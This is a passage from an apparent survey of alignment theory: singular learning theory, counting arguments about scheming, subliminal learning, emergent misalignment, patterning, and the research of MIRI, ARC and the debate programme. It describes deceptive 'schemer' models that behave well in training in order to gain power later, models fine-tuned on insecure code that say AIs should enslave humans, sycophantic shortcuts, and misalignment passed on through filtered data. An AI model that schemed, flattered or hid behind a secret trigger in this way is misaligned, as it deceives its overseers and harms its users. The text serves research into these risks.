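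Researchers who use SLT mostly accept this. Hoogland and colleagues call the connection an analogy, and Elliott and colleagues describe it as an open problem. They reply that the Bayesian theory provides predictions that experiments on ordinary training can test. They cite a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues of small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Under both Bayesian learning and gradient descent, the autoencoders jumped between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated coefficient changed suddenly at the jumps. Chen and colleagues proposed that every sudden change in ordinary training has a Bayesian counterpart.

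That reply is reasonable, but the experiments so far don't distinguish SLT from its rivals. The linear networks that Saxe and colleagues solved also learn in stages, and gradient flow alone explains why. Each component these networks learn constrains more of their weights, so under either account the learning coefficient should rise as the loss falls.

An experiment could try to tell these explanations apart by changing the size of the starting weights. Under gradient flow, smaller starting weights make the plateaus longer. The free energy formula doesn't include the starting weights, so it gives no reason to expect the plateaus to change.

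### Does a low coefficient mean good generalisation?

Joar Skalse raised a different objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), arguing that SLT doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. The theory identifies the solutions that Bayesian learning prefers, but doesn't show that these solutions do well on real problems.

Which function counts as simple depends on how the weights encode it. Suppose a model computes cx, where c depends on a single weight w. If c = w³ and the right value of c is 0, the loss near the solution grows as w⁶ and the coefficient λ is 1/6. For any other right value, λ = 1/2. If instead c = 1 + w³, the model can still represent every value of c, but c = 1 now has the low coefficient. Neither encoding is better unless, in practice, c = 0 is the right value more often than c = 1, or the reverse.

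According to SLT, if the model can represent the truth, the average excess loss of Bayesian learning on new examples falls roughly as λ/n, so a task whose correct solution has a low λ needs less data. But applying this to real networks assumes that the correct solutions to real tasks have a low λ, which still needs explaining. Sterkenburg and colleagues made much the same objection to the popular claim that gradient descent favours simple solutions.

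A better defence is empirical. In the transformers that Wang and colleagues studied, heads with low coefficients followed short general rules and heads with high coefficients had memorised phrases, so in this case the coefficient agreed with an ordinary idea of simplicity. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a very small model and doesn't show why the agreement should hold elsewhere. Skalse's objection also matters less for developmental interpretability, which can use the coefficient to detect changes without assuming that it explains generalisation.

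Elliott and colleagues expect the preference for simple solutions to do harm in some cases. They point out that where alignment research offers any guarantees, as in the work of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, those guarantees assume that training gets close enough to the best policy. By their formula, Bayesian learning can favor a worse policy after n attempts as long as its extra regret is less than (log n)/n times its advantage in the coefficient. The coefficients of the first and last stages of the mouse experiment differ by about 300. With that difference, Bayesian learning could still favor the simpler policy after 10,000 attempts even if its regret were up to 0.28 higher, on a task where the maximum reward is 1. After a million attempts, the margin would be 0.004.

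## What could a theory of training say about a model's values?

If Bayesian learning can favour a simple policy over a better one, training might similarly favour simpler values over better-aligned ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider training data for which perfectly aligned behaviour has the lowest loss. Under the free energy formula, learning could still favour a simpler, less aligned solution while the data were limited, even though developers had specified exactly what they wanted.

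### From data to behaviour

Developers can't write values into a model's weights, so they choose training data that they hope will instil them. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they are people's choices between answers. Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, starts from a list of written principles. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that all these methods work by changing the training data. The data shape the features and circuits that form inside the model, and these determine how it behaves in situations that the data didn't cover. Nobody understands either step well enough to work backwards from a wanted behaviour to the data that would produce it.

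The main worry is that a model will learn a shortcut instead of human values. Human values include many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a model needs many precisely set weights to represent them all. A rule of thumb that agrees with those values on most training examples may need far fewer. For example, telling people what they want to hear would fit most of a dataset of well-liked answers.

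Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learned to fit straight-line relationships. The transformers first approached a general solution with a low estimated learning coefficient, then moved to one that had memorised the training problems and had a higher coefficient. The formula suggests that the simpler solution would come first, although here it also worked on new problems. Nobody has measured whether an honest model is more complex, in this sense, than a dishonest one with nearly the same loss, so the argument shows that such a failure is possible but not how likely it is.

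In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions produce part of its training data. A theory that assumes the data is fixed would therefore cover only part of how developers now train models.

### Counting goals

The same gap in knowledge underlies a long-running dispute about deception. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word "schemer" for a model that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers is based on counting possible goals. A model with almost any ambitious long-term goal would have a reason to behave well in training, since bad behaviour would lead developers to change the goal. Developers intend only a few goals, so most of the goals compatible with good behaviour in training belong to schemers.

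Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of this argument, which gives every goal equal weight, from a looser one that he finds more persuasive. In the looser version, so many goals would lead to scheming that it deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid those goals. He put the chance of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models trained by standard methods and sophisticated enough to scheme.

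Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. For example, a network might learn to answer a yes-or-no question about strings of ten bits by training on half of the 1,024 possible strings. There are 2^512 ways to answer the other half, all compatible with perfect training accuracy. On average, these get half of the new strings right, and fewer than one in 100,000 gets 60% right. Yet networks often learn simple rules of this kind almost perfectly. Gradient descent clearly doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the training data, so counting those functions is a poor guide to what it will find. Belrose and Pope think the same is true of goals.

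A defender of the counting argument can reply that one should count weight settings instead, since training is more likely to find a function that many settings produce. This version is more reasonable, but it requires knowing the volumes of weight space that produce honest and scheming models, and nobody has estimated them. Belrose and Pope's objection removes one reason to expect schemers, but it isn't evidence that a model will be honest.

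Knowing how often training produces a schemer would settle the dispute. This frequency is the share of runs that would end in a schemer if developers trained the same model many times on the same data, with different random starting weights. It could depend on details that neither side's argument includes, such as whether the model forms its goals before or after it learns that it is in training.

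For a small network, researchers can run the training many times and count how often a given outcome appears. They can't count schemers by watching behaviour in training, because schemers and honest models behave alike there. They would need either a way to read a model's goals from its internal structure or a theory that gives the share of training runs that produce schemers.

### How training on one example affects another

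Fine-tuning has a simpler version of the same problem, because training on one prompt also changes a model's answers to others. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give an approximate formula for the effect of a single small step. Training on example u changes the log-probabilities of the possible next tokens at example o by about

−η · A · K · G.

Here G is how fast the loss rises with each of the model's raw scores at u. K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a change at u carries over to o. A converts changes in the raw scores at o into changes in log-probability.

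They used it to explain an odd feature of preference training. The model receives pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. A popular method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the loss

−log σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The margin m is the rise in the preferred answer's log-probability since preference training began, minus the rise in the rejected answer's, and β is a constant. Suppose both answers start at a log-probability of −50, and training takes the preferred answer to −60 and the rejected one to −90. The margin is then −10 − (−40) = 30, so the loss has fallen even though the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely.

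Researchers had already seen preferred answers become less likely during DPO training, which DPO's loss allows but doesn't explain. Ren and Sutherland trace it to the downward push on rejected answers. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and one step of gradient descent pushes down the log-probability of the last. The step raises the other two raw scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely answer's score rises most. With a learning rate of 1, the probabilities become about 90%, 9% and 1%. The middle answer loses about six percentage points, even though the step didn't target it. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

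If the preferred and rejected answers were single words, DPO's upward push on the preferred one would more than make up for the squeezing. But long answers soon diverge, and the two pushes then act on different text. The downward push also affects similar passages in the preferred answer, and can squeeze them too if they aren't what the model would have written itself.

This explains a known result, but it also suggested a remedy that could have failed. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones would start out less improbable. They reported better results than with the usual procedure.

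### Learning a preference from numbers

Sometimes a trait carries over between examples that seem to have nothing in common. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers and fine-tuned a student, the same model without the instruction, on what was left. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and over 60% afterwards.

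In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, using 10,000 sequences for each animal. In one set of runs, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. This happened only if the test used the same opening instructions as the fine-tuning. Without any opening instructions, the share was 12.9%.

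Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a network small enough to analyse. It classifies handwritten MNIST digits and has ten outputs for the digits, plus three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on the digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and trains only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, without any digit images or labels. Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. On average, the student classified 55% of new digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

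### Why the student can't move away from the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the first step of such training. Let θ₀ be the starting weights that the teacher and student share, and let Δ be a small step that the teacher takes from there. For some input x and a single output f, write g for the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀). The teacher's output on x has then moved by about g·Δ. The student is still at θ₀ and trains to close this gap. With the squared loss, its step is

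s = η(g·Δ)g,

and therefore

s·Δ = η(g·Δ)² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The same is true with several outputs or inputs, where the right-hand side becomes a sum of squares. Since Δ is a step that lowers the teacher's training loss, a small student step with s·Δ above zero lowers that loss too. This holds for any x, so a step on random noise can improve digit recognition.

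For example, if the models have two weights, with g = (1, 2) and Δ = (0.3, −0.1), the teacher's output moves by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the student's step is s = η(0.1, 0.2). The student's second weight rises, although the teacher's fell. But s·Δ = η(0.03 − 0.02) = 0.01η, which is positive, so the student's step is still partly in the direction of the teacher's.

If the student starts from different weights, the gap depends on both the teacher's gradient and the initial difference between the two outputs. The right-hand side is then a product of two different numbers, so it can be positive or negative. The student might still move towards the teacher's trait, but it isn't guaranteed to.

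Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend Ren and Sutherland's formula to this network in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, following the digit outputs instead of the weights. Their one-step result has the same squared form and helps explain two details of the experiment. With only three spare outputs, each noise image reveals the teacher's change along at most three directions, so more spare outputs should transfer more. They also argue that random noise tests a wider range of directions than structured images do.

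### From one step to a whole training run

Real training takes many steps, and the student leaves the shared starting point after the first one. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared two gradients throughout training, one for matching the spare outputs and one for reading digits. The two gradients pointed in a similar direction on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 would mean unrelated directions.

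This slight agreement was essential. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, the student matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. A milder defence, which kept the student's spare outputs close to their original values early in training, lowered accuracy only to 49%. Removing the helpful part completely isn't a practical defence against bad traits, because it requires knowing which trait to look for and being able to measure it.

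The theorem's assumption of small steps also matters in practice. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, found that students at first did better as their teachers moved further from their shared starting point, then did worse. In a test of a more ordinary channel, a teacher that could classify both digits and clothes had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and its student was trained only to match its digit outputs on digit images. A narrow network picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion, and two convolutional networks picked up almost none. A student can therefore fail to pick up a trait if the outputs it copies contain too little information about that trait.

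### Does the theorem explain the language models?

It is less clear whether the theorem explains the owl result. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model towards a trait when added to its internal activity. For each of 16 animals, they extracted a vector from the teacher and tested whether it changed the original model's preferences. The strength of this effect predicted fairly well which animal preferences would transfer to the student. In Qwen, none of the preferences transferred for the four animals whose vectors had no effect. This prediction is useful because it can be made before the student is trained.

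*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers another explanation. It treats the teacher as essentially a random network that turns a preference into a pattern of numbers, which only a student with very similar internal structure could trace back to the preference. On this account, the preference transfers only if the student and teacher share starting weights, and small changes to the numbers, such as shuffling them, should destroy the signal.

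Both claims now look too strong. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small Pythia models that share some parts of their history but not others. They compared each student with control students, which had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference:

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise among those students |
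|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The preference can transfer between models that started from different weights, though far more weakly. In a second family of models, sharing the pre-training text helped at least as much as sharing the starting weights. Such transfer between models with different starting weights is consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition under which a student can't move away from its teacher but doesn't rule out transfer when that condition fails.

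Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers that preserved only how often each one appeared. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while larger OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. Much of the signal in the small models was therefore just a change in how often the student produced each number.

Researchers also disagree about which training methods produce transfer. Nief and colleagues found none when they updated all of a model's weights. They found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable correction to frozen weights, and it was strongest when the correction was neither too small nor too large. Blank and colleagues concluded that transfer also requires an optimiser such as Adam. But Tang and colleagues produced it with plain gradient descent on all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. These results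 may all be correct for the models tested. The theorem can't reconcile them because it gives the sign of the effect but not its size.

The effect matters for safety because developers often train new models on the outputs of older ones. Cloud and colleagues showed that a teacher could pass on misalignment as well as a liking for owls. Filtering out bad content wouldn't reliably stop this, since the numbers contain none.

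### Emergent misalignment

Training on openly bad data can also change a model's behavior far beyond the task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

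The apparent reason for the insecure code strongly affected how often the model gave misaligned answers elsewhere. In a control experiment, the users in the training data said they wanted the code for a computer-security class. The model learned to write the same sort of code but gave almost no misaligned answers elsewhere. Someone who saw only the assistant's code in the two datasets could hardly have guessed which one would cause misalignment.

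No theory predicted this. The team found it by accident while studying whether fine-tuned models can describe their own behaviour. Before publishing, they showed researchers a long list of possible findings with the real ones mixed in, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers found internal features that became more active in the misaligned models, including one associated with morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. Strengthening this feature made a model more misaligned, and weakening it had the opposite effect. On this account, the model already represented a bad character, and fine-tuning made that representation more prominent.

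This doesn't explain why training changes the model's whole character when bad code alone would fit the data. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model drifted back to general misalignment. For the same size of change to the weights, the general solution had a lower loss and was more robust to random noise.

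The counting dispute lacks facts like this one. Two solutions fit the training data, and measurements show which one training is more likely to produce and suggest why. A low learning coefficient also roughly indicates tolerance of noise, so researchers could in principle have used singular learning theory to predict the result. But the measurements came after the discovery, and researchers knew which two solutions to compare only because one had already appeared.

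Ren and Sutherland's formula has a similar limitation. It could estimate how one step on insecure code changes the answer to a question about humans and AI. But a researcher would first have to think of that question, and K would keep changing during training.

### Patterning

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to work in the other direction, from a wanted internal structure back to the training data. Their starting point is the susceptibility, the measure that Gordon and colleagues used to group tokens. For small changes to the training data, the effect on a model's internal structure is

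dμ = χ dh,

where dh is the change in the data, dμ is the change in the chosen measurements of internal structure, and the table χ contains the susceptibilities. To get a wanted change in structure, one solves this equation for dh. There are usually many solutions, and Wang and Murfet take the one that changes the data least.

Wang and Murfet first tested this on induction heads, in the 3-million-parameter language model that earlier work on the learning coefficient had used. They used susceptibilities to identify the repeated phrases most closely tied to the heads. They then retrained the model with the tokens in these phrases counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual in the loss, using four random starts for each setting. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form with a weight of zero, and formed earlier with weights of two and four. Models with a weight of four often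 had three such heads, while ordinary models had one or sometimes two. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a copying circuit is of little use if the loss doesn't reward copying. The reweighting also had side effects, such as changes in how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words.

The other test is closer to the problem of values. Small transformers were trained to classify strings of brackets, such as (()()), as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly. One checks the nesting, and the other only checks that the two numbers are equal. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned.

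At equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the rule with the lower learning coefficient, so Wang and Murfet looked for data that would change the coefficients. Suppose adding one unit of string type P raises the nesting rule's coefficient by 3 and the counting rule's by 1, while adding one unit of type Q raises them by 1 and 3. To lower the nesting rule's coefficient by 1 and raise the counting rule's by 1, one solves 3p + q = −1 and p + 3q = 1, where p and q are the units of P and Q to add. The solution, p = −0.5 and q = 0.5, means removing half a unit of P and adding half a unit of Q.

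They measured the susceptibilities in 30 trained models and found two revealing types of string. One type is correctly nested except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. The other has nearly equal numbers of each bracket but is often out of order. They made more of each type and trained 100 new models on each version of the data:

| Training data | Average score on the omitted strings |
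|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| With more almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

A score near 1 means the model checks the nesting, and a score near 0 means it only counts. When the training data had more almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned to count. Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the added strings were no evidence about which rule was right, but they still changed which one the models learned. Nobody could have predicted this from the number of rules that fit the data, because the same two rules fit in all three cases.

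Wang and Murfet predicted the direction of both changes before retraining, which makes this one of the better predictions in the field. However, one of the changes did not come about as they intended. They expected the almost-equal strings to raise the counting rule's coefficient, but both rules' coefficients fell, and the nesting rule's fell further. They suggest that the additions may have been too large for an equation that is exact only for tiny changes. The method also depends on the unproven analogy between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, though their results give it some support.

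The language model in these tests is about 10,000 times smaller than the larger Olmo 3 model. Even at that size, measuring the susceptibilities took so much computation that Wang and Murfet did it on only enough text for about 4,000 training steps, then reused that text to train for up to 20,000 steps. They haven't tested whether any safety property responds to this kind of intervention. The bracket experiment also began with trained models that followed each rule and a test that distinguished them. To steer a large model away from scheming in the same way, researchers would first need examples of scheming models and a reliable way to recognise them.

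## What has theory-first alignment research produced?

Wang and Murfet published their patterning experiments only in 2026, but some other theory-first programmes have had ten years or more to produce results. These programmes started from different questions: what an ideal reasoner would be, how often a network will do something rare, how people can reward work they can't check, and what structure a network has to form to predict well.

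### Defining an agent before building one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003 (MIRI, 2024). From 2013 its main research was on agent foundations, an attempt to give exact definitions of ideas such as belief, goal and decision, so that people would know what they were trying to build.

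Belief is a good example of why the standard definitions weren't enough. Ordinary probability theory describes a reasoner who instantly sees every logical consequence of what it knows. For such a reasoner, the probability that a far-off digit of π is a 7 must be 0 or 1, because the digit follows from the definition of π. Any real reasoner has to guess the digit until it has calculated it.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a theory of such guesses, called logical induction. It treats probabilities as market prices. A contract pays $1 if a mathematical statement proves true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The only condition on the prices is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

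Suppose a market always charged 5 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a particular distant digit of π is a 7. About one digit in ten seems to be a 7, so a trader who bought every contract would gain about 5 cents per contract on average, and the total would grow without limit. To prevent this, the price must approach 10 cents in the long run, unless some quick method predicts the digits better. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set prices that no quick trading strategy can exploit for unlimited gain, and that these prices eventually agree with logic. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and the proof gives little idea of how long the prices take to reach that agreement.

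In 2017, MIRI moved much of its effort to a mostly unpublished project to find a basis for alignable AI that didn't depend on gradient descent. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. He also thought the work was going too slowly given how soon advanced AI might arrive. He wasn't referring to MIRI's work on agent foundations, which continued on a smaller scale. The update also praised infra-Bayesianism, a framework from Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false.

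MIRI's change of strategy in 2024 went further, because it now thought alignment research of any kind was very unlikely to succeed in time. Some of its staff had not expected GPT-4 to be so impressive, or politicians and the public to take the risk of extinction so seriously. MIRI made policy and communication its priorities, as its *April 2024 newsletter* (2024) repeats, and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart disagreed, arguing that research was the institute's greater strength beyond the short term.

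MIRI gave up on the timetable more than on the idea that understanding should come first, since the halt was supposed to last until understanding had greatly improved. But more time wouldn't necessarily have made agent foundations testable on trained networks. Logical induction makes no predictions about a network trained by gradient descent, so MIRI couldn't have used experiments on such networks to check whether it was getting closer to its goal.

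### Outputs too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, starts from the measurable problem that random tests can miss rare catastrophic behavior. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in ten million. A developer who tests it on a million random inputs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If people then send the model a billion requests, it will behave catastrophically about 100 times.

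Knowing how a model works could make it easier to estimate the probability of very rare catastrophic outputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding a catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the probability of each condition separately and multiplying the results would take about three million. This method depends on the conditions being independent, however. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be a trillion times higher than the estimate.

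ARC calls reasoning of this kind a heuristic argument. Its initial estimate treats quantities as independent, and is corrected when someone finds a connection between them.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They picked tokens that a model ranks first on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion, and measured the true frequencies with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method then had to estimate these frequencies with only 65,536 runs of the model. They compared two approaches:

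- **Importance sampling** draws inputs that are more likely to trigger the output, then corrects for having done so. Suppose the output appears only when two particular words occur, each with probability 1/1,000. If the method includes each word half the time, a quarter of its samples trigger the output. Each of these counts for only 1/250,000, which gives the correct answer of one in a million.
- **Activation extrapolation** never looks for a triggering input. The more sophisticated version records the network's internal activity just before the output, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. The 65,536 records then give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works if the parts are independent as well as uncorrelated.

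Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the formula p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. Both forms of importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, whose simpler version was barely better than always guessing the same number. The ranking was the same on four kinds of input that Wu and Hilton had set aside until they finished designing the methods.

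The approach closest to ARC's theory therefore did worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton still think the first approach is worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the output. For example, if a network computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. Treating the output as random still gives a good estimate of its probability. A model that misbehaved only when it saw a secret password would pose a similar problem.

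*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds faults in both approaches. For the rarest outputs, one form of importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events because uncorrelated parts needn't be independent. (If x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x².) The paper instead breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If each of eight steps has a probability of one in ten, given the steps before it, the whole event has a probability of one in 100 million.

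### Estimates without running the network

In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that for every kind of network there is an estimator that, given an explanation of the network's structure, does at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation may be about as long as the network's list of weights, and no person needs to understand it.

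The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, it has to deduce its answer from the network's structure. Suppose someone tries a hundred inputs and the network outputs 1 on all of them. Sampling would give the estimate that the network nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern would take those hundred outputs into account but wouldn't extrapolate from them to other inputs.

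Deduction can take less computation than sampling. For example, if a single neuron's input z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of its output, max(z, 0), is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average to within about 0.001 takes around 340,000 samples.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended such calculations to whole networks. MLPs are fully connected networks like the ones in earlier examples. The paper's method, cumulant propagation, starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the averages, variances and correlations of the neurons in each layer from those in the layer before. More detailed versions also track how far groups of three or four neurons depart from a bell curve. The method computes its estimate from the weights, without running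 any inputs through the network.

For a fixed number of layers, the method provably needs less computation than sampling by a factor of n, the network's width, if the network is wide enough and the required error is small enough. The proof covers only polynomial nonlinearities, but the experiments used the common max(z, 0). At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

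The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. It beat all the alternatives tested until the probabilities were nearly a hundred times smaller.

This theory also made predictions that could have failed. It implied that the squared error would shrink as 1/n^K, where K measures how much detail the method tracks, and the measured errors followed this curve in wide networks. It also implied that the error would stop shrinking with width if two corrections were left out, and this happened. But all the networks had random weights, so these predictions concern the accuracy of an algorithm, not what a network will learn.

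The method's main limitation is that it drops most dependencies among many neurons, which can matter a great deal in a trained network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training updates the weights, and ARC expects it to be much harder. By the end of 2025, ARC had partial results for networks with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It has since announced a contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

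ARC eventually aims to train a model until the estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. Training on an estimate calculated from the weights could penalise an event that never comes up in the training samples, which ordinary training can't do. In a small trial, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used such estimates to train a network of width 8 to copy a random network of width 16. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

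Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make human researchers obsolete. He is fairly confident that every behaviour of a network has an explanation, but thinks there is a less than 50% chance that finding one is about as easy as training the network. He also thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months, whereas MIRI's early work had no comparable test.

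### Arguments too tangled to check

Estimating how often a model does something bad requires a way to recognise bad outputs. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to do this. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

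In the recursive version, debater A breaks its answer into smaller claims, and debater B picks the one it considers false. A then breaks that claim down, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim the judge can check. If every claim splits into ten, nine rounds are enough for an argument with a billion basic claims, and the judge checks only one of those claims.

This fails if B knows that the argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. There are quick ways to show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For instance, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

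Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime. A divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. B can quickly check that the number isn't prime, so it knows at least one claim is false. But neither debater can work out which, because that would mean factoring the number. B has to guess, and will usually pick a true claim and lose the debate.

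In prover-estimator debate, B estimates the probability that each of A's claims is true and no longer has to find the false one. A then chooses an estimate to dispute. If one of A's 100 claims is false and nobody can tell which, B can give each a probability of 99%. Together these estimates imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to reject A's conclusion. B's estimate for each true claim is only one percentage point too low, so A can't show that any estimate is badly wrong without finding the false claim.

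The paper proves that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small changes in the estimates don't change the final answer much. The argument about ranges of factors isn't stable. If the number were prime, a dishonest B could still give each claim a 99% probability, and A would have only tiny errors to dispute. An honest A would need a stable argument instead. Mathematicians' short proofs of primality provide one for prime numbers, but nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for AI safety have stable arguments.

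The proof also assumes that the judge gets the simplest claims right and that the debaters play well. The theory of training is relevant to the second assumption. Resolution points out that debate is useless if its safe outcomes exist in theory but practical training can't reach them.

Debate is one possible route to an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training procedure's chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low once quantities such as data and training time are large enough. Such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to prove one for them. It hopes to prove theorems based on assumptions about training, then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible.

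Even then, a guarantee about debates wouldn't necessarily cover what a model does outside them. A scheming model could argue honestly for as long as honesty wins debates, and still behave differently elsewhere. Alignment research therefore needs a theory of how rewards shape a model as well as a theory of what to reward.

### A shape predicted in advance

Simplex, a research organisation, studies what training produces. It uses computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible.

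A hypothetical machine has three hidden states, A, B and C. It emits one letter at each step, and an observer sees only the letters. In state A it emits "a" 80% of the time and "b" and "c" 10% of the time each. States B and C favour "b" and "c" in the same way. After each letter, the machine has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and otherwise moves to one of the other two at random.

The observer starts with a belief of one third for each state. Seeing "a" changes this to 80%, 10% and 10%. Allowing for a possible move between states makes it 73%, 13.5% and 13.5%. If the next letter is "b", the belief becomes about 38%, 56% and 7%. The three probabilities add up to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle with the states at its corners. Each letter maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeating this for all possible sequences can produce a fractal of copies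 within copies.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) predicted that a transformer trained on the output of such a machine would form the same shape inside itself, even though the training data contain only letters and no information about hidden states or triangles. The researchers calculated the fractal for a machine of this kind, called Mess3, and trained a transformer to predict its output. They then recorded the residual stream (the running total of the layers' results) at every position for all possible inputs, and looked for a two-dimensional view of these recordings that matched the predicted shape.

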